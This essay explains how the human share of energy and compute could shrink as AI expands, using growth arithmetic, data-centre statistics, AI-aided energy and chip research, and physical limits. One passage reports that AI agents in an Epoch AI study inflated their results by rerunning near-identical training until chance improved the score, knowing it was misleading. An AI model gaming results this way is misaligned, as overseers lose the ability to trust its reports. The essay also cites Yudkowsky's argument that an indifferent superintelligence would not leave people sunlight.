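# Does it matter if the human share of energy and compute shrinks as AI expands both?

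## What does it mean for the human share to shrink?

The human share of energy and compute is the fraction of the world's energy supply and computing capacity that goes to people rather than AI systems. Computing capacity is the number of calculations that machines can carry out each second. People today have nearly all of both, because AI systems run on people's behalf. If AI finds new sources of energy and designs faster hardware, the total might grow many times over while the amount people hold stays the same. The human share would then fall towards zero without anyone losing energy or compute.

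Whether a shrinking human share would be bad depends on two quantities that people tend to confuse. One is the amount people have, measured in watts, operations per second or goods. The other is their share, which is that amount divided by the total. The amount can hold steady, or even rise, while the share collapses.

Sunlight is an extreme case. Earth receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that this sunlight amounts to roughly 5.5 million exajoules a year, or about 8,600 times the energy the world economy now uses. People who could use all of it, and nothing else, would have a tiny share of the Sun's output but more energy than any society in history.

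Economists make a version of the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects AGI to raise output quickly while the market value of labour falls behind, and proposes giving workers "a small sliver" of the new output. The share can be small because total output would be so large. If an economy grows a hundredfold, 5% of its output is five times everything it used to produce.

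*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) treats AGI as a recipe for turning compute into useful work, and compute as an ingredient that stays finite however good the recipe gets. AGI could arrive long before there is enough compute to shrink anyone's share by much. Superintelligence is a further step, in which AI is far more capable than people at nearly everything.

### Energy, power and compute

Energy is the capacity to do physical work, such as heating a room or moving a car, and is measured in joules. Power is the rate of using energy. One watt is one joule per second, so a 10-watt bulb uses ten joules every second it is on. A gigawatt is a billion watts and a terawatt is a trillion. Energy statistics usually use exajoules per year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Dividing the joules by the number of seconds in a year gives the average power in watts. World energy supply passed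 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of about 19 terawatts. Nachtrieb and Smith start from 633 exajoules per year, or almost exactly 20 terawatts.

A human body needs very little of this. A physics lecture from UC San Diego, *The Human Machine* (2016), converts a diet of 2,000 to 3,000 kilocalories a day into 100 to 150 watts. The brain uses about 20 of those watts. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (2025) gives a world average of 2.9 kilowatt-hours a day, or 120 watts. At Yudkowsky's round figure of 100 watts each, all human bodies use 800 gigawatts.

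A human body burns about 100 watts, so eight billion people burn about 0.8 terawatts. The world economy uses 20 terawatts, or about 2,500 watts per person, on heating, transport, factories and farms. The energy that bodies burn equals only 4% of that. So a promise that people will "keep their energy" could mean enough to keep them alive, or about 25 times as much, enough to keep them living as they do now.

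Data centres are still small on this scale. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that they used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is an average of 55 gigawatts. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts their share of the world's electricity at around 1.5%. Their share of all energy is about 0.3%.

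Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), answering one chatbot prompt takes something like 100 trillion operations, and training a leading model takes about 10^26. If every person on Earth did one calculation a second, the training would take 400 million years.

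### How fast a fixed amount becomes a small share

Write h for the human amount, R0 for the total at the start, g for the total's growth rate and t for the years that have passed. Then

share = h / (R0 e^(gt))

Suppose people keep all of today's 20 terawatts but gain no more, while total power grows continuously at a rate g. The human share starts at 100% and halves each time the total doubles, which takes ln 2 / g years, or about 0.693 / g. At 15% a year, the share halves every 4.6 years, and at 3% it halves every 23 years. Slower growth delays the decline, but the share still approaches zero for as long as physical limits don't stop the growth.

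The human share can shrink even while the human amount grows. If the total grows at a rate g and the human amount at a slower rate n, the share shrinks at a rate of g − n. The table compares a human amount fixed at 20 terawatts with one that grows continuously at 2% a year, against a total growing at 15%.

| Years from start | Total (TW) | Share if people keep 20 TW | Human amount growing at 2% (TW) | Share in that case |
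|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 100% |
| 10 | 90 | 22% | 24 | 27% |
| 20 | 402 | 5.0% | 30 | 7.4% |
| 30 | 1,800 | 1.1% | 36 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 36,000 | 0.06% | 54 | 0.15% |

In the last row people have nearly three times the energy they started with, and about one part in 660 of the total.

The 15% growth rate is a bold assumption. Nachtrieb and Smith take it from the recent growth of data-centre power demand and apply it to the world's whole energy use, which is growing far more slowly, by 1.7% in 2025 according to the Energy Institute. A more careful version applies the 15% only to the machines' part. If all data centres are counted as AI, starting at 55 gigawatts, and everything else stays at 20 terawatts, the human share remains above 90% for about 24 years and falls to one half after 39. It approaches the pace of halving every 4.6 years only later, whereas the simple formula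 has it falling at that pace from the start.

Restrepo's model has a fraction of the same form. It divides the compute needed to replicate everyone's work by that amount plus all the machine compute in the economy. The numerator has a ceiling and machine compute grows without limit, so the fraction goes to zero. But wages in the model settle at the value of the compute that a worker saves, which stays above zero.

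### Using, owning and directing

"Human share" can mean the part of energy and compute that people use, own, or direct. People use a resource when it serves their needs, own it when they hold legal title to it and collect the income, and direct it when they decide what it does next.

When a person asks a chatbot a question, one company may own the chips that process it and another may rent them to run the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the leading models, mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI notes in *AI Chip Users* (2026).

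Still, every party in that chain is a person or a company that people run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the top five AI developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other uses include serving cloud customers and running the recommender systems that pick what people see on social media. Across data centres in general, most of the work is serving video, processing payments and running business software, according to Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026). Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. An AI agent on a long programming job chooses many of its own steps, but it is writing a program that somebody requested.

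So for now the human share is close to 100% under all three meanings, and a growing data-centre sector does not by itself shrink it. The three shares will differ when AI systems start to put energy and compute to uses of their own that no person chose or benefits from. For example, people could own every power station through their shareholdings but use only a thousandth of the output, while AI managers reinvest the rest in more power stations. Or people could own very little and live well on an allowance.

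Reinvestment is hard to classify as human or AI use, even before AI has any aims of its own. AI companies already use many times more compute on experiments and discarded models than on the final training run of a model they release, according to Ostrovsky. That compute serves no user today and counts as human use only because people expect to benefit later. Counting it that way becomes harder to justify the longer the benefit is delayed.

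All of this concerns humanity as a whole, not each person. The 71% of AI compute held by five companies counts toward the human share, even though most people have little or no part in it. Sharma similarly cautions that the averages in his own per-head figures can hide an extreme skew.

### Watts or operations

The value of a fixed amount depends on whether it is measured in energy or compute. Sharma calculates the available compute by multiplying total power by the fraction that goes to computing and by the number of operations hardware performs per joule. For 2026 he sets this efficiency at 10^12 operations per joule, well below what chip makers quote, to allow for cooling, memory and idle time.

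Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that hardware efficiency doubles about every two years. A person with a fixed 100 watts for computing could run 10^14 operations a second on Sharma's figure, and about 29 times as many after ten years if the trend held. Data centres have already seen similar gains. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) reports that their electricity use rose by about 6% between 2010 and 2018 while their computation grew by 550%.

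A fixed quota of operations, by contrast, takes less and less power to supply but never gives its holder more operations. Sharma's central estimate for one human brain is 10^16 operations a second, though published estimates run from a tenth of that to ten times as much. Supplying 10^16 operations a second takes about 10 kilowatts today. On the same trend, it would take 350 watts after ten years and 12 watts after twenty, which is less than the brain itself uses.

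Fixed watts and fixed operations also shrink at different rates as shares of the world's compute. If total energy grows by 15% a year, chips improve by 40% a year, and the fraction of energy going to computing stays constant, the share held by someone with fixed watts halves every 4.6 years, as does their share of energy, provided the old chips keep being replaced. The share held by someone with fixed operations halves about every 17 months. Anyone drafting a guarantee, whether as a physical quantity or as a percentage of the total, would first have to decide whether to define it in energy or operations.

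Better software complicates the comparison because it gets more out of each operation, so a fixed number of operations can produce more answers each year. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently dropped at least tenfold a year, far more than hardware gains of 40% can explain. None of this progress helps with food or warmth, though. A body needs 100 watts however efficient chips become, so watts remain the better measure for physical needs.

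How far the human share has already fallen also depends on the unit. If we count brains as compute, as Restrepo does, eight billion of them at 10^16 operations a second come to about 8 × 10^25. Sharma's estimate for all the world's AI-type computing in 2024 is 2 to 11 × 10^21, so by this measure people still hold more than 99.9% of the total. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that pace machines would match brains eight to ten years after 2024. The brain figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, which would move the date by about two years either way. Epoch AI also doubts that compute can keep growing at recent rates for long unless the economy is transformed. Even so, the human share could fall much sooner in operations than in watts.

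### Where a fraction could matter

If the amount of energy and compute humans have is secure, it isn't obvious why anyone should care how large the total is. The total could still matter in four ways.

A shrinking share could affect people most directly through prices. People buy land, food and energy in markets, and an income that is enough today may not be enough once far richer buyers, human or artificial, want the same things. In that case, securing a fixed number of watts or dollars would not ensure that people can still afford what they need.

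The question of power is whether people can keep the amount they have. A group with a thousandth of the world's resources may depend on the goodwill of whoever directs the rest. Yudkowsky uses his sunlight figure to argue that Earth needing so little of the Sun's output is no reason to expect a superintelligence indifferent to people to leave them that sunlight.

Some of what people value depends on comparison with others, such as status or having the best house on the street. Having much less than others may therefore be painful even for people who lack nothing.

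Value forgone is the hardest to see, because everyone is still at least as well off as before. If people keep 20 terawatts out of 36,000, the other 35,980 might have supported longer lives or many more people. Whether that is a loss depends on what the power is used for instead.

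## Is AI already finding new energy and faster hardware?

The idea that the human share could shrink quickly assumes that AI will find new energy and design better hardware. By December 2026 AI had done a little of each. It had helped a company find underground heat in Nevada and redesigned small parts of Google's chips. But most of the current growth comes from companies buying chips and building data centres because they expect people to pay for AI.

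### Geothermal, fusion and materials

Geothermal power stations make electricity from hot water underground. Hot springs mark some reservoirs, but others, called blind systems, leave no sign at the surface, and a company that drills in the wrong place loses the cost of the well. Zanskar (2025), a geothermal exploration company in Utah, announced in December 2025 that its AI tools had located a blind system in western Nevada, which it named Big Blind. The company says it is the first blind system that the US industry has found and confirmed as commercial in over 30 years. According to ThinkGeoEnergy's *Zanskar Announces Discovery of Big Blind Geothermal Site in Western Nevada, USA* (2025), Zanskar used its prediction software to pick the area, chose precise drilling targets, and in July and August 2025 drilled two wells that reached permeable rock, which lets water flow through it.

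The wells show that the reservoir exists, but generating electricity from it requires a power station, and the United States has built few geothermal ones. Zanskar's *Unlocking the Geothermal Revolution* (2026), a set of slides for New Mexico legislators, counts one geothermal plant built on a new site in the past ten years. Zanskar lists more than 100 projects and over 3 gigawatts of capacity for sale. If all that capacity came into service, it would supply about 0.015% of the 20 terawatts the world uses.

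Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, could one day supply far more energy. The leading type of experimental reactor is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a plasma, or electrically charged gas, at around 100 million degrees. The magnets need constant adjustment, and in 2022 researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to work out how to control them in a Swiss research tokamak called TCV. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* cites that work as a forerunner of the partnership the company began in October 2025 with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

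Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. The company uses DeepMind's software TORAX to simulate the plasma and look for efficient ways to run the machine, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). The two companies also plan to test whether AI can help operate the reactor. Commercial Fusion, a trade publication, notes that DeepMind works on modelling and control, not on SPARC's core design. In January 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *The Tokamak Times* described a further project, a "digital twin" or detailed computer model of SPARC, which relies on software from Nvidia and Siemens.

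SPARC is an experiment to show that a tokamak can release more energy than it takes in. When the partnership began, the company expected to turn it on fully in late 2026 or early 2027. Electricity for customers would come from a later commercial plant, from which Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts. So AI may help fusion power arrive sooner, but it has not yet added any to the grid.

In materials research, AI has so far made the search faster. Chemists test candidate materials on a computer with machine-learned force fields, neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. The software company Schrödinger made its force fields run about four times faster with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes one of Schrödinger's technical leads, who says companies can now screen molecules in days instead of months.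 A faster search might lead to a better battery or solar cell, but somebody still has to make the material and manufacture it cheaply.

Google DeepMind also applied AlphaEvolve to calculating how much each power station should produce to meet demand without overloading any line, a problem grid operators face all the time. A neural network that had found workable answers in 14% of cases found them in over 88% after AlphaEvolve improved it. Better answers can help operators manage the electricity they already have, but they don't create a new source of it.

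### Chips and code

In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The method therefore suits problems where a computer can measure success, such as speeding up a calculation.

Google DeepMind (2025) published the first results in May. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, one of the basic operations in Google's Gemini models. That operation ran 23% faster, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%. The operation therefore took up about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to a circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU, and engineers adopted it after checking that the circuit still worked.

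Another early gain came from scheduling. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign tasks to machines, which continuously recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. That is a lot of machines, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is equivalent to growing 0.7% about every two days.

By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next generation of TPUs. Google put one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs directly into the silicon, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called the design counterintuitive but efficient. Google's announcement gives no figure for how much the circuit improves the whole chip. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for choosing what a computer should discard when its fast memory fills up, a job that had taken people months.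 The chip-making company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to run simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, several times faster.

Some of these gains will make later gains easier, and they could compound if AI helps design chips that are then used to train better AI. For now, they are small compared with the chip industry's ordinary progress. Epoch AI's trend of 40% more operations per joule each year comes from a study published in 2024, before AlphaEvolve existed.

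The number of chips is growing faster still. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia's H100 chip went on sale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total sold at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Running all those chips at once would take over 10 gigawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

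### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, while world electricity use grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres built mainly for AI used 50% more, according to a report on the same research by Enlit, an energy industry publisher. The energy needed for a given AI task keeps falling, but more people use AI, and they use it for tasks that need more energy.

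Still, data centres caused only about 7% or 8% of the worldwide increase in electricity demand. They use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, so their 17% growth added around 70 terawatt-hours, out of a total increase of roughly 940. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes nearly 45% of the increase to buildings, a category that includes data centres but also air conditioners, heat pumps and household appliances. Industry had the next largest share.

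The IEA projects that data centres will use around 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world electricity. That is growth of 14% a year from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, close to Nachtrieb and Smith's 15%. The 2030 figure averages out to 108 gigawatts, or about half a percent of all the energy the world uses now. If AI were the only thing driving up energy use, the total would hardly rise this decade.

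### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to move data centres into space, where clouds don't block solar panels and a satellite that follows the line between the day and night sides of the Earth can stay in sunlight almost all the time. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* links the idea to the difficulty of getting power on the ground. Developers who can't wait for a grid connection can build their own power supply at a higher cost, and once they are off the grid anyway, they can consider orbit too.

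Very little of this hardware exists. In November 2025, Starcloud, a start-up in Washington state, launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one Nvidia H100. Starcloud was the first company to run such a chip in orbit, according to Quartz (2026). China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites and had run a version of Alibaba's Qwen language model on them. Google plans to launch prototypes carrying its TPUs by 2027.

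The applications to regulators are much larger. Starcloud has asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch 88,000 satellites, and SpaceX has asked for up to a million. SpaceX's application was still under review in May 2026, according to New Space Economy. Applying costs little compared with building the satellites, so an application is weak evidence of how many a company will build.

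The main obstacle is the cost of launches. Scientific American reports that orbital data centres will not be profitable unless launch costs fall substantially, and that independent experts think their environmental effects could be worse than those of data centres on the ground. But if launches become cheap, land and grid connections would no longer limit growth, and orbital data centres would matter far more to the human share than anything AI has found underground.

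### Can AI do the research itself?

AI could speed up the expansion much more if it took over the research behind better models, chips and power sources. The best evidence so far is about AI research, because the companies that build AI can study their own work.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a way to track this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people only supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully on its own.

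IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic reached these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each was. The ratings used a 0 to 5 scale from Epoch AI, which had applied it to more than sixty research tasks.

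The main weakness of these figures is that a Claude model judges Claude's own contribution. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Even an accurate rating would not measure how much AI speeds up research, since a company can give AI many easy tasks and still wait for people to finish the hard ones.

Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could solve one of the hard problems, inventing a new training method for language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their work with SDPO, a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

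GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% without correcting for the fact that its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they knew this was misleading.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, didn't match SDPO, even though it was probably in their training data. Astra came closest by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. They also point out that progress has been exceptionally fast, and the result covers only one task and models that already have successors.

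People working with AI do get faster. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up compares one model with another, on a single task with a clear measure of success.

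METR also spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to a summary by the non-profit Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR's best guess is that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping human researchers. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

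The evidence suggests that AI is substantially speeding up research that people still direct. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that AI is accelerating the company's work but can't yet design and develop its own successor unaided. This speed-up affects the total supply of energy and compute only indirectly. A better model gets more out of each operation but doesn't itself add chips or power. Supply grows if the model makes AI useful enough that customers pay for more data centres.

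### Money, construction and discovery

A rough calculation separates the growth in compute that comes from better chips from the growth that comes from more power. If world AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year and each joule does 40% more operations, then the power behind the chips must grow about 2.4-fold, because 1.4 × 2.4 is roughly 3.3. These factors multiply, so logarithms give the fairest way to divide the credit:

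efficiency's part = ln 1.4 / ln 3.3 ≈ 28%

The other 72% comes from running more hardware on more power. The share is similar at OpenAI, where Epoch AI estimates that data-centre power tripled in 2025 while compute grew about fourfold. On those figures, extra power accounts for around 79% of the growth.

The IEA's electricity data fit less well. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but AI-focused data centres used only 50% more electricity, so extra power explains 37% of the growth on those numbers. Part of the mismatch is probably due to how each source counts. Epoch AI counts every chip sold as if it ran at top speed, while the IEA counts the electricity that data centres actually use. Some chips don't yet have a data centre to run in, and others run below capacity. OpenAI's figures avoid part of this problem because they compare the power and compute of one company, so the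 true split is more likely to favour construction.

Discovery by AI explains only a small part of the growth in compute. People designed most of the better chips, and a better chip adds to the world's compute only once somebody buys it. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026, to around $700 billion. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest AI data centres, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. At that price, $700 billion would buy about 22 gigawatts of data centres, or roughly a thousandth of the power the world already uses.

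Money alone can't speed up the expansion indefinitely. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit. Some of these shortages take years to resolve. Because of them, the IEA's demand projection for 2030 has stayed close to the one it made in 2025, despite an investment boom since then. AI would have to help people make and install this equipment faster before it could set the pace of the expansion. The IEA thinks demand could exceed its projections after 2030 if investment clears the bottlenecks and people quickly take up energy-hungry uses of AI.

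## How far could energy and compute grow?

Shortages of turbines and transformers can slow growth for years, but the lasting limits are physical: how much fuel the Earth holds, how much sunlight reaches it, how much heat it can give off and how much power the Sun produces. These limits also determine how small the human share could become, because if human use stays fixed, its share stops shrinking once the total stops growing.

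### The time to each ceiling

Nachtrieb and Smith use one rule to work out when growing energy demand would reach each ceiling. If demand starts at D0 and grows at a steady rate r, it reaches a ceiling C when D0 e^(rt) = C. Taking logarithms gives

t = k / r, where k = ln(C / D0)

The world uses 633 exajoules of energy a year, and the sunlight reaching Earth is roughly 8,600 times that. Demand would match that sunlight in about 300 years at 3% annual growth and about 60 years at 15%. The whole Sun puts out 1.2 × 10^16 exajoules a year, or 19 trillion times present demand. Demand would match that output in about 1,000 years at 3% and 200 years at 15%. Each number of years is the natural logarithm of the ratio of supply to present demand, divided by the growth rate.

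The time it takes to reach a ceiling grows only with the logarithm of the ceiling's size, so mistakes about that size hardly matter. A ceiling ten times higher would delay the date by 77 years at 3% growth, or by 15 years at 15%. Mistakes about the growth rate matter far more, since halving the rate doubles the time to reach any ceiling.

Fuel is a stock that runs down, so it needs a slightly different formula, k = ln(rR / D0 + 1), where R is the energy in the stock. The largest stock is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors. Each cubic metre of seawater contains about 33 grams of it, from which Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold 15.8 trillion exajoules. That is over 20 million times the energy in all the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium, and would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use.

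| Ceiling | Size | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil, gas and uranium | 644,000 EJ | 115 | 34 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 5.5 million EJ a year | 300 | 60 |
| Waste heat that would bring Earth to 100 °C | 14 million EJ a year | 330 | 67 |
| Ocean deuterium | 15.8 trillion EJ | 680 | 147 |
| The Sun's whole output | 1.2 × 10^16 EJ a year | 1,020 | 204 |

The projected dates for running out of deuterium are unrealistic for anyone who stays on Earth. At 15% growth, fusion plants in the last year before it ran out would release heat more than 400,000 times as fast as sunlight reaches Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation keeps fusion growing until the deuterium runs out in 2200, even though they calculate that the planet would overheat long before then.

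### Would energy use really grow by 15% a year?

The 15% growth rate applies only to data centres, which would need 39 years to catch up with all other energy use. If only they grow at that rate, both dates are delayed by those 39 years, so energy use would match Earth's sunlight in about 100 years and the Sun's output in about 243. If all energy use instead kept growing at 2025's rate of 1.7%, it would take about 530 years to match Earth's sunlight and 1,800 to match the Sun's output.

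Even data centres may not sustain 15% annual growth. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, their electricity use grew by 12% a year over the five years to 2024, when it reached 415 terawatt-hours. The IEA's scenarios for 2035 range from about 700 terawatt-hours, if people adopt AI slowly, to just over 1,700, if they adopt it quickly. Growth of 15% a year from 2024 would give about 1,930, more than the IEA's highest scenario.

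AI could also raise energy use indirectly by making the economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that this would add only 1% to 4% to world energy demand by 2035, because most of the extra growth would be in rich countries and in services that need little energy.

Nachtrieb and Smith also give AI's share of the world's electricity use in 2024 as 1.5%, which is the IEA's figure for all data centres, not just those built for AI. Jones (2026) reports in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* that AI-focused data centres are on course to triple their use to 465 terawatt-hours by 2030. This implies that they used about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, a third of the total for all data centres.

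In the paper, AI uses as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, but the paper's growth rates give a later date. If AI starts at 1.5% of electricity use and grows at 15% a year while other uses grow at 2%, it matches them in 2056. If other uses grow at 2.9%, the recent rate for electricity that the paper quotes, the date is 2059. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts even faster growth in world demand, 3.6% for 2026, which would move the date to about 2060 if it continued. Counting only AI-focused data centres could make the date earlier or later, because they start from a smaller share but are growing faster.

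Nachtrieb and Smith list reasons why growth might slow, such as higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human-written text to train on. Their simulation leaves these out and holds the growth rates constant. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company, and the paper calls collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step". His job is no reason to doubt the arithmetic, which anyone can check. But the paper's urgency comes almost entirely from the 15% figure, which has the weakest support of any number in it.

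### Why waste heat limits growth on Earth

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it powers a chip, a car or a factory. Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space as infrared light. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If people release extra heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat too.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, turn this into a formula. Earth absorbs an average of about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and its average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If people add Q watts per square metre, the warming is

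ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q / 238)^(1/4) − 1]

Today Q is 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with about 2.7 for the heat trapped by the greenhouse gases that people have added. Waste heat therefore has almost no effect on the world's climate now, although it already warms some large cities. But it would remain a problem even if all energy came from sources that emit no carbon dioxide.

Balbi and Lingam discuss three dangerous levels of warming. Some ecological models suggest that rapid warming of 6 °C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 °C, the planet could begin to lose its water to space. The table applies their formula to each level, and to 1 °C for comparison.

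| Warming from waste heat | Power use (TW) | Multiple of today's use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1,700 | 85 | 148 | 30 |
| 6 °C | 10,400 | 520 | 209 | 42 |
| 12 °C | 21,500 | 1,080 | 233 | 47 |
| 42 °C | 87,900 | 4,390 | 280 | 56 |

Nachtrieb and Smith set their heat limit at the boiling point of water, which is much too high to be a useful warning. Their result also implies a starting temperature of about 255 kelvin, which is what Earth would have without its natural greenhouse effect. Starting from Earth's actual average surface temperature of 288 kelvin shortens the time to boiling from 67 years to 62 at 15% annual growth. At that rate, warming would reach 6 °C after about 42 years.

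Balbi and Lingam's simple formula probably underestimates warming. For a heat release of 1.2 watts per square metre, it gives 0.36 °C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The formula also leaves out warming from greenhouse gases.

Solar power causes less warming than fusion or fossil fuels because most of the sunlight that panels collect would have heated the Earth anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. With perfectly black panels, this is about 30% of the energy collected, so people could collect about 35,000 terawatts before reaching 6 °C of warming. That allows an extra 8 years of growth at 15% a year, or 40 years at 3%. Covering the whole planet with such panels would warm it by about 27 °C and leave no light for plants.

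People could also offset waste heat by blocking sunlight, for example with giant shades in space. Earth radiates about 121,000 terawatts at its present temperature. Machines could release that much heat without warming the planet only if people blocked all the sunlight, so with this option too, more power for machines would mean less light for plants.

Balbi and Lingam see three possible outcomes for a society whose energy use keeps growing. It can make its planet uninhabitable, stop increasing its energy use, or move that use into space. The third option would require moving the machines that use the energy as well, because energy collected in space and beamed home would still turn into heat on Earth.

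### Collecting the Sun's output

Data centres in Earth orbit would be a small start. The largest version of the idea is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960. The collectors could each follow their own orbit and be added gradually, whereas a solid shell around the Sun would be unstable. They could power computers on board or send energy elsewhere by laser or microwave. A swarm would have far more surface than a planet for radiating heat. A complete swarm would block Earth's sunlight unless its builders left a gap.

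Astronomers often describe growth on this scale with a classification that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III uses the output of its galaxy. Later writers made the scale continuous:

K = (1/10) × log10(P / 10^6 watts)

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, which puts it at about 0.73 on Carl Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale. Using all the sunlight that reaches Earth would put it at 1.12, and using the Sun's entire output would put it at 2.06. Kardashev calculated that energy use growing at 1% a year would reach that last level, known as Type II, in 3,200 years.

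Beyond the Sun, the speed of light eventually limits exponential growth. If a civilisation spreads outwards in a sphere and uses every star inside it, the number of stars, and so its energy supply, rises with the cube of the radius. The supply's growth rate therefore cannot exceed three times the speed of light divided by the radius. Growth of 15% a year reaches this limit at a radius of 20 light years, and growth of 3% at 100 light years. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that this would happen about 240 and 1,340 years from now, respectively. The civilisation could still expand after that, but its growth rate would keep falling.

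These calculations give the earliest dates the ceilings allow, and building a swarm could take much longer. Balbi and Lingam cite estimates of 10 million to a billion years for settling the whole Milky Way, so a civilisation that reached Type II quickly might still be millions of years from Type III.

### How much computing a joule can provide

Compute has grown faster than energy use because each new generation of chips does more with a joule. Physics limits this too, at least for computers that erase information as they work. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, states that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

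E = k_B T ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so a joule is enough to erase 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

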